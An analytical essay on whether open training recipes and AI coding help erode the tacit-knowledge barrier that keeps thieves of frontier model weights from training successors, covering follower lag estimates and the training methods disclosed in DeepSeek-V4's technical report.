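# Whether open recipes and AI coding assistance are eroding the tacit-knowledge barrier to frontier AI training

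## Why stolen weights alone do not let a thief train a successor

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes their weights an obvious target for theft. A thief could use the stolen model but could not train a more capable successor, because training takes know-how that the file does not contain. People who study the risk of theft have long taken some comfort from this.

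How much the need for training know-how hinders a thief depends on how scarce that know-how is. Several developers now publish long accounts of how they trained their models, a few projects release everything, including their training logs, and AI systems write and debug training code. But the largest training runs have become harder to operate, and the leading laboratories keep much of their method secret.

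### How developers train a model

The weights belong to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two nodes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Before training, the weights are random numbers. Software then feeds the network a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network computes a probability for each possible next token. A formula measures the mismatch between those probabilities and the real text as one number, the loss. An algorithm called the optimiser shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. The process then repeats with the next batch.

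A training run repeats that step over an enormous amount of text. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a book-length account by the company that trained SmolLM3, reports that this small model with 3 billion weights was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token, which gives about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for SmolLM3.

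Much of the work comes before the main training run. Developers collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and filter out harmful or useless material. They choose an architecture (the layout of the network), a data mixture and a long list of settings. They test these choices in ablations, small trial runs that usually change one thing at a time. Hugging Face's team relies on ablations because intuition misleads. For instance, adding scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training text.

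Pretraining, the first stage of learning, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's full state, so that they can go back when a chip fails or the loss suddenly jumps. Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet good at giving users what they want. In post-training, developers shape the model's skills and behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct mathematical result. This stage needs less compute than pretraining but a great deal of human work. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then building it into a product.

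### What the file contains and what it lacks

A weights file is a list of tensors, which are grids of numbers of known sizes. A reply to the forum question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that the tensors often have informative names. Some files also include architectural details. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed only two other things a thief needs to use a model. These are chips to run it on, at an estimated cost then of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

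A file of stolen weights lacks nearly everything needed to train another model. It does not include the training data, the code that cleaned the data and synchronised thousands of chips, the learning-rate schedule, or the optimiser's running totals, which are saved in a checkpoint but not needed in a finished model. It also does not record which runs the team abandoned and why, or the working habits an engineer on night duty uses to decide whether a jump in the loss will pass or requires a restart.

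Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post with a note that it was done quickly, that stealing weights reveals the architecture "but not much else". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect training methods, is slightly less categorical, acknowledging in a footnote that access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them. Neither work estimates how much the weights reveal.

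Banerjee adds an exception for models trained on the developer's own internal documents, because a thief could extract trade secrets by questioning the stolen model. A reader of the post doubted that current frontier models were trained on such documents, and outsiders cannot easily check. Banerjee also remarks that a thief skilled enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. If so, theft of the weights alone may be fairly rare. It is still the case to analyse first, because it isolates what the weights are worth to someone without the recipe, meaning a written description of how the developer trained the model.

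### The barrier argument

The comforting conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Training a successor takes know-how, on top of chips and data.
2. The weights do not contain that know-how.
3. The thief cannot get it elsewhere in useful time.

If all three hold, a thief with only the weights has a model that falls further behind the frontier over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give figures that can be used to estimate how fast. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Compute for training frontier models grew about fivefold a year. Together, these make effective compute (raw arithmetic adjusted for better methods) grow about fifteenfold a year, so a stolen model that matched the frontier on the day of the theft would be behind by a factor of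 about fifteen in effective compute twelve months later. The threefold figure comes from a period that ended in 2023, so it is a rough guide to the present pace. Know-how alone would not close the gap, since a thief who learned every method but bought no more chips would still miss the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

The best testimony for the first premise comes from people who have trained models and described what went wrong. Hugging Face had trained several families of models before SmolLM3, yet its team still had to restart the run after 1 trillion tokens. According to the team's playbook, published reports "only show what worked". Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, goes further in the abstract of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Both sources describe the same team's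 experience with a small model. Also according to the playbook, two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, so even when know-how is indispensable, very few people may need to have it.

The second premise looks sound for a successor trained from scratch. It matters less for one built from the stolen model, because the thief already has the product of the most expensive stage of training. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A thief who fine-tunes the stolen model therefore needs only part of the know-how its makers needed.

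Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Open recipes weaken it, and few developers start from scratch anyway. Hugging Face notes that the Chinese developer of the Qwen models started from Llama's architecture, and that another Chinese model, Kimi K2, started from DeepSeek-V3's. Each team inherited years of other people's debugging. AI assistance also weakens the premise if it can fill in what the recipes omit. Secrecy supports the premise most directly. Growing scale supports it too, because a recipe proven on a few thousand chips may leave out faults that appear only on many times more.

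"Useful time" can be understood through what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call shelf life, which is how long an insight remains an advantage before something better replaces it or others discover it for themselves. That may be weeks or years. Know-how that a thief obtains after its shelf life has run out helps to rebuild an old model but does little for a new one. The researchers consider know-how obtained earlier to be worth more than a model, because it gives "the capacity to build frontier AI" again and again. But they add that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out.

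### Withheld, unwritten and practised know-how

The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in 1966 by writing that we can know more than we can tell. A cyclist, for example, can keep her balance without being able to say how. The sociologist Harry Collins showed that such knowledge can be observed in a laboratory. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or words. His example was a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. A Moscow group had reported exceptionally high values for about 20 years, but no Western laboratory came near them until the summer of 1999, when a Glasgow team succeeded after exchanging visits with the Russians. A member of that team later repeated the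 measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins's definition covers both knowledge that people could easily write down and knowledge that perhaps nobody could. In a later article, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he separates out the part that is tacit "for no deep reason", because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. He also observes that all kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to the learner and mostly occur together. This makes the barrier hard to judge from outside. An engineer who fails to reproduce a frontier run cannot tell whether the missing knowledge is in a competitor's private files or in its staff's habits.

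Know-how for AI training can be sorted by what would remove it as an obstacle. One kind is withheld know-how, which is written down but kept secret by its owner. For example, the proportions of web text, code and mathematics in a closed model's training data sit in a configuration file, and a competitor who read the file could use them the same day. Publication or a leak removes this obstacle. Hugging Face published the full list of datasets for an early post-training mixture of SmolLM3. One dataset supplied about 1 per cent of the examples but about 11 per cent of the tokens, and Hugging Face told readers to balance a mixture by tokens. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an overheard phone call could leak an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of most current language models.

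Unwritten know-how is knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Much of it concerns failure. While developing its first small models, Hugging Face fine-tuned on a dataset that looked excellent and got a model that answered "How are you?" with equations. A conventional paper would describe the data that finally worked and omit this failure. The same bias is found throughout science. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that models that learn from published papers therefore do not learn about the approaches researchers tried and abandoned, and that more such papers do not help.

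Documentation removes unwritten know-how, and the playbook is itself a case of it. An AI system may also be able to infer what the writers left out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tested this on machine-learning papers. They imagine an agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, with four growing sets of resources:

- R₀: the paper alone
- R₁: also the papers linked to it by citation, with their code
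- R₂: also the results of running its own attempt, such as error messages, logs and scores
- R₃: also the code and run results of a wider group of papers with similar methods

Tacit knowledge is then the set K of decisions that the agent cannot determine from R₀ but can determine from R₃. The PaperRepro system moves from R₀ towards R₃ by borrowing components from related code, running the result, using the feedback to repair it, and then applying practices common to the field. On 40 recent papers, the performance of its code differed from that of the official implementations by 10.04 per cent on average.

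This is evidence that an AI can reconstruct details human writers omit. However, the definition counts only knowledge that the agent can recover, so the result cannot show how much it cannot recover. Each rung of the ladder also depends on something scarce at the frontier. The leading laboratories do not publish their code, so an agent cannot borrow from it. An agent can rerun a typical paper's experiment many times, but a failed attempt at frontier pretraining may use up weeks on tens of thousands of chips.

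Practised know-how comes only from doing the work. After one round of post-training, SmolLM3's test scores looked fine, but when team members asked the model to talk like a pirate, it did not. They traced the failure to a bug in the data-processing code, which had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the training data. Hugging Face wrote down the advice to talk to a model before trusting its scores. It is harder to write down how to know which odd request to try, or when an odd answer points to a bug rather than a weak model. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes the same skill in experienced researchers, who can see that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to explain fully how they know.

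Practice removes this obstacle. Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Learning this way is expensive for an outsider, because each lesson requires a training run. It is quicker to hire people who already have the experience, as the Glasgow physicists did when they brought a Russian colleague into their laboratory.

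Some of the knowledge that engineers now learn through practice may simply be unwritten, and AI may help to write it down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into concrete steps that novices can use. The method needs records of what the experts did. A leading laboratory has years of these records for its own engineers, which a thief who stole only the weights would not have. If the method works for training runs, the laboratories' new recruits are likely to benefit before any thief does.

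### A trick that worked for no known reason

One well-documented case does not fit neatly into any of these kinds. Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer, and each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block. In the standard version the block multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies a simple function φ to the result and multiplies by another matrix. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher, tried replacing the first part with a gated linear unit, or GLU, which has an extra matrix P and multiplies two results together element by element:

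GLU(x) = (Px) ⊙ φ(Wx)

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) reports that the basic gated version of the Transformer raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 72.76 to 73.95. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence".

The improvement held up when retested in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which compared many proposed changes in models of similar design. Replacing φ with a function called GeLU barely lowered the final loss, from 1.865 to 1.863, but GeLU with a gate lowered it to 1.807 with the same model size and amount of arithmetic. Gating did not always help, as another gated variant scored 21.96 on a question-answering test, below the plain model's 24.60. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still adopted the gate,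 and one version of it is now the default.

A partial explanation of the trick came six years later. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much simpler network with two layers and random inputs. The analysis uses a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, which records, for every pair of training examples, how strongly a weight change made for one affects the output for the other. The ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest eigenvalue is its condition number κ, and the number of training steps needed to reach an error ε grows in proportion to κ log(1/ε). With n examples and inputs of dimension d, the gate lowers κ from the order of n/d to the order of n/d², so the network learns in fewer steps. In the paper's experiments, the gap between performance on training data and on new data stayed about the same, which suggests that the benefit is mainly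 speed. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism explains the gain in a transformer with dozens of layers.

For six years nobody could explain why the gate worked, but that kept nobody from using it. The formula fits on one line. A thief would probably find the gate in the weights file itself, since each block has three matrices where the plain design has two. The file would not include the function φ, but there are only a few common candidates to try. This is close to what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge, in which a scientist does something that matters without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit. Early laser builders copied a short electrical lead in this way. The missing theory of the gate gave no laboratory an advantage because nobody had it, unlike know-how that a laboratory withholds, leaves unwritten or learns through practice.

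Engineers repeating an old model can use its training tricks with little difficulty, even if nobody can explain why they work. Building a new model is harder because, without a theory, engineers cannot deduce whether a trick will still help in a much larger model or alongside some other change. They have to test it, and Hugging Face warns that promising results in small trials sometimes fail to carry over to large runs. Choosing which of a thousand possible tests to use the chips for again takes practised know-how.

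### What evidence would show the barrier moving

The know-how barrier is the difficulty that remains once a group has weights, chips and data, so the clearest evidence would come from groups with similar chips. The barrier is shrinking if newcomers who employ no veterans of the leading laboratories match the frontier after ever shorter delays, using comparable compute. They must match the frontier as it stands when they finish, because rebuilding a two-year-old model shows only that two-year-old know-how has become easier to acquire. AI agents would provide strong evidence if they got a large training run through faults that no manual describes, because that would replace practical experience. Success on well-documented tasks would mainly show that they can recover what people left unwritten.

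If well-equipped groups followed the best public recipes and still fell further behind, that would suggest the barrier is growing. So would a widening gap between the failure rates of newcomers' and experienced teams' training runs as clusters get larger. Technical reports that omit details earlier ones included would also suggest a growing barrier, at least for withheld know-how.

If a group fails because it lacks chips, its failure is not evidence about its know-how. Conversely, a group that relies on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may appear to have mastered frontier training even if it hasn't. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward.

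## Repeating an old result and keeping up with the frontier

Training a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, can become easy while training one as good as today's best stays as hard as ever. The fixed-level barrier is the difficulty of reaching a given level of capability, such as GPT-4's. Cheaper chips, published recipes and debugged software all lower it. The moving-frontier barrier is the difficulty of matching the best models that exist when a follower finishes training. Improvements that everyone shares need not lower this barrier, because the leaders buy the same chips and read the same recipes.

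Suppose the frontier rises by r points a month on some scale of capability, and a follower needs c months to copy a model that is at the frontier when the work starts. When the copy is ready, the follower is behind by

gap = r × c

If better tools halve c, the fixed-level barrier has fallen. But if r has doubled in the meantime, the gap is unchanged, and if r has tripled, the gap has grown by half.

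### Five to ten people

In April 2025 OpenAI published a recorded discussion between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and engineers who had trained GPT-4.5. The engineers thought that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which had originally taken hundreds.

That is a huge drop in about two years, but the estimate is for OpenAI. Those five to ten people would start with the company's code, its cleaned data, its records of earlier runs and their own memory of what went wrong. Most of the original effort went into building these things, which an outsider would still have to do. The estimate therefore shows that know-how keeps its value once a laboratory has it, but not how many people a laboratory without it would need. Hugging Face's guess of two or three people for Llama 3 relies more on public material, though it too comes from an experienced team.

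In the same conversation, the engineers treated GPT-4 as a job for a small team but GPT-4.5 as close to the limit of what they could do. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the software that trained GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so they spread the run over several, and he said the old software was already at the edge of what they could keep up with. They were also still finding bugs during the run, including one in a basic summing function.

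### From GPT-3 to the first reasoning models

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the model's 175 billion weights. Training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The think tank Rethink Priorities later traced who had produced similar models and studied nine models in detail. Two of them looked like failed attempts. One was PanGu-α, from a team led by the Chinese company Huawei, which had more weights than GPT-3 but was trained on far less text. The other was GPT-NeoX-20B, from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that had set out to replicate GPT-3 but ran short of chips and finished with a model about a ninth of the size.

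The Israeli company AI21 Labs released a model of GPT-3's size about 15 months after GPT-3. Meta, which explicitly aimed to replicate GPT-3, took two years to produce OPT-175B. In *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, Cottier (2022) used Meta's model to estimate the compute and talent a copy required. He found that the cost had fallen a good deal in those two years, thanks to cheaper computation, published information and open software. Even so, only well-funded companies and collaborations between companies, universities and governments had succeeded. The frontier had also advanced by then. A month before OPT-175B came out, Google announced PaLM, which by the usual rule of thumb took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

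The barrier to reaching a fixed level of performance has kept falling since then. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up to a given level of frontier performance within a year.

Followers were much quicker with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and published little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with open weights, just over four months later, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares such episodes to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it. Similarly, a small academic team came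 close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that an approach works is a valuable part of know-how, and a company reveals this when it sells the product.

R1 did not quite match o1. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran models from three periods on benchmarks typical of each, and R1 fell 12.1 points short on their combined score. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. Their main finding is that the time open models took to match each period's first closed model roughly halved from one period to the next.

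That target is fixed, so the halving applies to the fixed-level barrier. They also report how often the leading developers released models, so readers can count how many models the leaders released while the followers were catching up.

| Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Average interval between leaders' releases | Leaders' releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
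| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | updated DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

The followers became more than three times as fast when measured in months, but they still arrived two or three of the leaders' releases behind every time. The last column is only a rough guide because releases are not equal steps, and a company that ships every seven weeks probably improves less with each one. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if c had fallen and r had risen to match.

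### How far behind open-weight models are in 2026

Developers of open-weight models are the easiest followers to study because anyone can test their models. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. In an earlier version of the analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, it was three months. The test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of resamplings of the data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag for 2026 rises from four months to six.

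The answer also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, as DeepSeek's V4 model shows. DeepSeek wrote in its April 2026 technical report that V4 was 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quoted the figure and added that the distance felt greater. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, then estimated V4's ability from the results of 16 benchmarks, taking each task's difficulty into account (CAISI 2026). It found V4 close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 looked level with models only two months old.

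The other six months fairly clearly come from the difference between public and unpublished tests. V4 got 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, against 91 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test of moving programs from one programming language to another, V4 got 44 per cent and Opus got 60. Developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, but not towards one they have never seen. CAISI also fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. Eight months is therefore the better figure for judging whether a follower has learned to train frontier models.

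In July 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) looked at a wide range of tests and estimated that the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier overall. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Many observers concluded that month that the gap had gone, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI on a narrower set of tests, which involved building web pages.

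scaling01 also makes a distinction that most headlines miss. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leaders were where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to get to where the leaders are now. The second figure has to be a forecast, and for Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, it came to between about 9 and 11 months, twice the backward-looking gap. Someone who asks when an outsider will be able to build today's best model wants the forward-looking number, but nearly every published estimate is of the other kind.

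Results for hacking skills fall in the same range. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* got that figure from a different set of tests on a newer open model. The most recent overall estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

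Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), written that June, fitted a straight line to open models' lag behind the frontier on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on that date. The piece was partly a joke about extrapolation, and its average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at around five months. Most estimates since 2023 lie between three and eight months, shifting with each big release but showing no steady trend. Over the same period, the cost of reaching any particular older level of capability has dropped sharply.

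### What a follower holds on arrival

Epoch AI's scores allow a worked example with real dates. On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, the highest at the time. Imagine a follower that decided that day to match it and needed six months. It would have succeeded on 18 May 2026. By then the leaders had broken the record at least five times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 159.4. The follower would hold a model about six points below the frontier. For scale, eight points is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. (Single scores are uncertain by several points, so the example is only approximate.)

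The follower then falls further behind until its next model is ready. If it starts copying GPT-5.5 Pro straight away and again takes six months, the copy will be six months behind the frontier on release and a year behind just before its replacement arrives, or nine months on average. Real open-weight developers do better than this as a group because several work at once, and estimates of the lag use whichever developer is ahead.

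*Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a company that instantly understood every innovation in a rival's new model would still have to train its own, which might take three months. In the example, the follower would finish on 18 February 2026 with the same score of 153.5, when the best closed model had 155.9. Removing the know-how barrier would therefore still leave about half of the six-month delay and rather less than half of the gap in points. To match the frontier, a follower has to aim for the level the leaders will have reached by the time it finishes, and it can't copy that from anyone.

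Followers also still have gaps in their know-how. According to the same article, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still need trial and error despite what they learn from others.

### Three ways to measure the barrier

Lag in months is the easiest measure to obtain, but it also reflects distillation and compute, and followers have about a tenth as much compute as the leaders. Release dates distort the lag as well. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, so followers were further behind than a comparison with public models suggested. The same lag also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete,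 and that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months, the leader can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower can, here 1.74 times. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long.

The developers in these estimates are also experienced. DeepSeek and Moonshot have trained several generations of large models, and a new group would probably lag by at least about as much as they do.

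The number of people needed is a closer measure of know-how, since it should fall as recipes and tools take over work that once needed specialists. But it depends almost entirely on who those people are and what they start with, as the GPT-4 estimate shows. It is also usually a guess, like the number OpenAI's engineers gave in conversation, which outsiders can't check.

The success rate of newcomers with enough chips would be the most direct measure. Nobody has a good figure, mainly because groups that fail seldom announce it. Two of the nine models in the Rethink Priorities project were failures, but its researchers could only study attempts they had heard of. Experienced laboratories also fail. ChinaTalk relays Chinese press reports, based on unnamed insiders, that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and had lost core staff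 to competitors. DeepSeek had by then trained some of the best open models in the world. If the reports are right, the public learned of the failure only through leaks, and a change of hardware was enough to make DeepSeek partly a newcomer again.

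## What detailed technical reports disclose and what they leave out

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), the technical report released with the two V4 models in April 2026, describes their design, settings and software in enough detail for an engineer to start building from it. Few developers this near the frontier publish as much. The report includes much of what eventually worked, but it omits the training failure that reportedly delayed DeepSeek by months in 2025. It is a good case for examining how far a group could get with a published recipe if it had chips and text but had never trained such a model.

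### The design

V4 comes in two sizes, Pro and Flash. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains hundreds of small feed-forward blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token, because the router picks six of 384 experts. DeepSeek lists the number of layers, their width and every other dimension for both models, though anyone with the weights would already have most of these numbers.

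The attention mechanism lets each token draw on earlier ones through a cache of entries, which becomes very large in a document of a million tokens. V4's layers mostly alternate between two ways of shrinking it. One merges every 4 tokens into an entry and uses only the most relevant entries (1,024 in Pro). The other merges every 128 tokens into an entry and uses all the entries. As a result, at a million tokens Pro needs a tenth of the cache of DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 27 per cent of the computation per token. DeepSeek gives the equations and has also published code for running the model, which readers can check if the equations are ambiguous.

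Another change concerns the path between layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector. V4 keeps four such vectors, the rows of a matrix X, and mixes them at every layer l:

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

Here A combines the four vectors into one input, F is the layer's own computation, C spreads the result back over the four, and B mixes the old vectors. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. If B stretched the signal by 10 per cent at each of Pro's 61 layers, the total stretch would be more than 300-fold. DeepSeek therefore forces B's entries to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to one. Such a matrix cannot stretch a vector, and neither can a product of any number of them.

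Know-how in this form is easy to pass on because it consists of a formula, a reason and one setting (20 rounds of rescaling rows and columns). Other researchers took it up quickly. Several papers analyse or modify the technique, including *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), which appeared that November.

### Training it

Pretraining for Pro used 33 trillion tokens and, by the usual rule of thumb, about 10²⁵ FLOP. Sequence length started at 4,000 tokens and increased in stages to a million. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, stayed there for most of the run and ended at a tenth of that.

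For post-training, DeepSeek first made separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then used more than ten of them to teach a single student model. The student writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists. The quantity to minimise is

L = Σ w_i D(student ‖ specialist_i)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and w_i is the importance of specialist i. DeepSeek does not disclose the values of w_i.

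Chips multiply short numbers faster and need less memory to store them. During post-training, V4's experts use 4-bit weights. The optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy of these weights, which the software rounds to 4 bits and then expands to 8 bits for the calculation, so the model trains with the same rounding it will have in use. The expansion loses nothing if the scales within each block of weights do not differ too much. DeepSeek's engineers checked this for their own weights, and anyone copying the method would have to check it again.

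V4's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel to them and back. DeepSeek wrote a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator, to process experts in waves, with one wave computing while tokens for the next are in transit. For each pairing of token and expert, the chip performs 6hd operations and the network carries 3h bytes, where h is the width of the model and d the width of the expert. The network therefore causes no delay as long as

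chip speed / bandwidth ≤ 6hd / 3h = 2d

For Pro, 2d is 6,144 operations per byte, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second needs a connection of about 160 gigabytes a second. A faster connection would help little. Anyone planning a cluster can use this inequality, and DeepSeek has also published the kernel.

The most instructive passage for a newcomer may be the one on rollouts, the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Chip failures and more urgent jobs can interrupt a rollout. DeepSeek's engineers explain that restarting interrupted answers from the beginning is mathematically wrong, because short answers are more likely to survive, so the model learns to be brief. If each token carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of interruption, 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers would finish uninterrupted, but only 37 per cent of 10,000-token answers would. DeepSeek's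 service instead logs every token as the model produces it and resumes from the log. Readers can now learn in a minute what someone probably first learned through practice. Without the warning, a team could spend weeks working out why its model's answers were getting shorter, since nothing crashes.

### Remedies without an explanation

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 described a pretraining run that never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. During V4's training, the loss jumped repeatedly, and returning to a checkpoint helped only until the next jump. The engineers traced the jumps to outliers (values far larger than the rest) in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make them worse. The engineers found two remedies that worked.

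One remedy is called Anticipatory Routing. Normally the same version of the weights processes a token and chooses its experts, so instability in one can worsen instability in the other. Anticipatory Routing processes tokens at step t with the current weights, θ_t, but chooses their experts with an older version, θ_{t−Δt}. This adds about 20 per cent to the running time, so it is used only when the loss jumps. The software first rolls training back a short way, then switches the method on, and later switches it off.

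The other remedy limits the two numbers multiplied in the gated block described earlier. Their product can become huge when both are large, so DeepSeek keeps one between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10.

DeepSeek does not claim to know why either remedy works. It calls a theoretical understanding "an open question for now" when it introduces them, and writes in its conclusion that their principles "remain insufficiently understood". DeepSeek also admits that, to reduce risk, it kept many components and tricks that had passed preliminary tests, which made the architecture rather complicated. Someone copying V4 cannot tell which of them it could do without. Like the unexplained gate, this uncertainty matters mainly to someone building a larger model, and DeepSeek would have the same difficulty.

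Outside researchers have begun to supply some of the missing explanation. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that high learning rates and small batches made routers concentrate on few experts, and that at the highest learning rate this concentration gave early warning of unstable training. This result is consistent with DeepSeek's suspicion of the router but does not explain why older routing choices help.

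*InfiX-V1* (2026), InfiX AI's report on a mixture-of-experts model with 209 billion weights, adds a cause that the V4 report does not discuss. A common 16-bit format is too coarse to separate two close router scores, so rounding alone can change which expert a token goes to. InfiX AI keeps the router's arithmetic in 32 bits. It also limits values in the gated block, but at 16 instead of 10 and only in the last few layers. The team added this limit partway through the run, after it saw jumps in the loss and found that 99 per cent of the values in those layers were below 10. Both companies credit the idea to gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. They got the idea from published work, but each chose its own limit, and InfiX AI based its choice on its own run.

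### How Muon spread

V4's optimiser, Muon, is the clearest case of know-how spreading through publication. AdamW, for years the standard choice, adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats the weights in a layer as a matrix. Any proposed update M factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V give directions and Σ gives the strength of the update in each. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, so that the weak directions count as much as the strong ones.

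Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and repeatedly applies a polynomial that turns each strength s into

as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 for eight rounds. The early rounds each more than triple small strengths, and by the end of the eight the strengths are close to 1. Two more rounds with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5 bring them closer still. For example, a strength of 0.70 becomes 0.97 and then 1.00.

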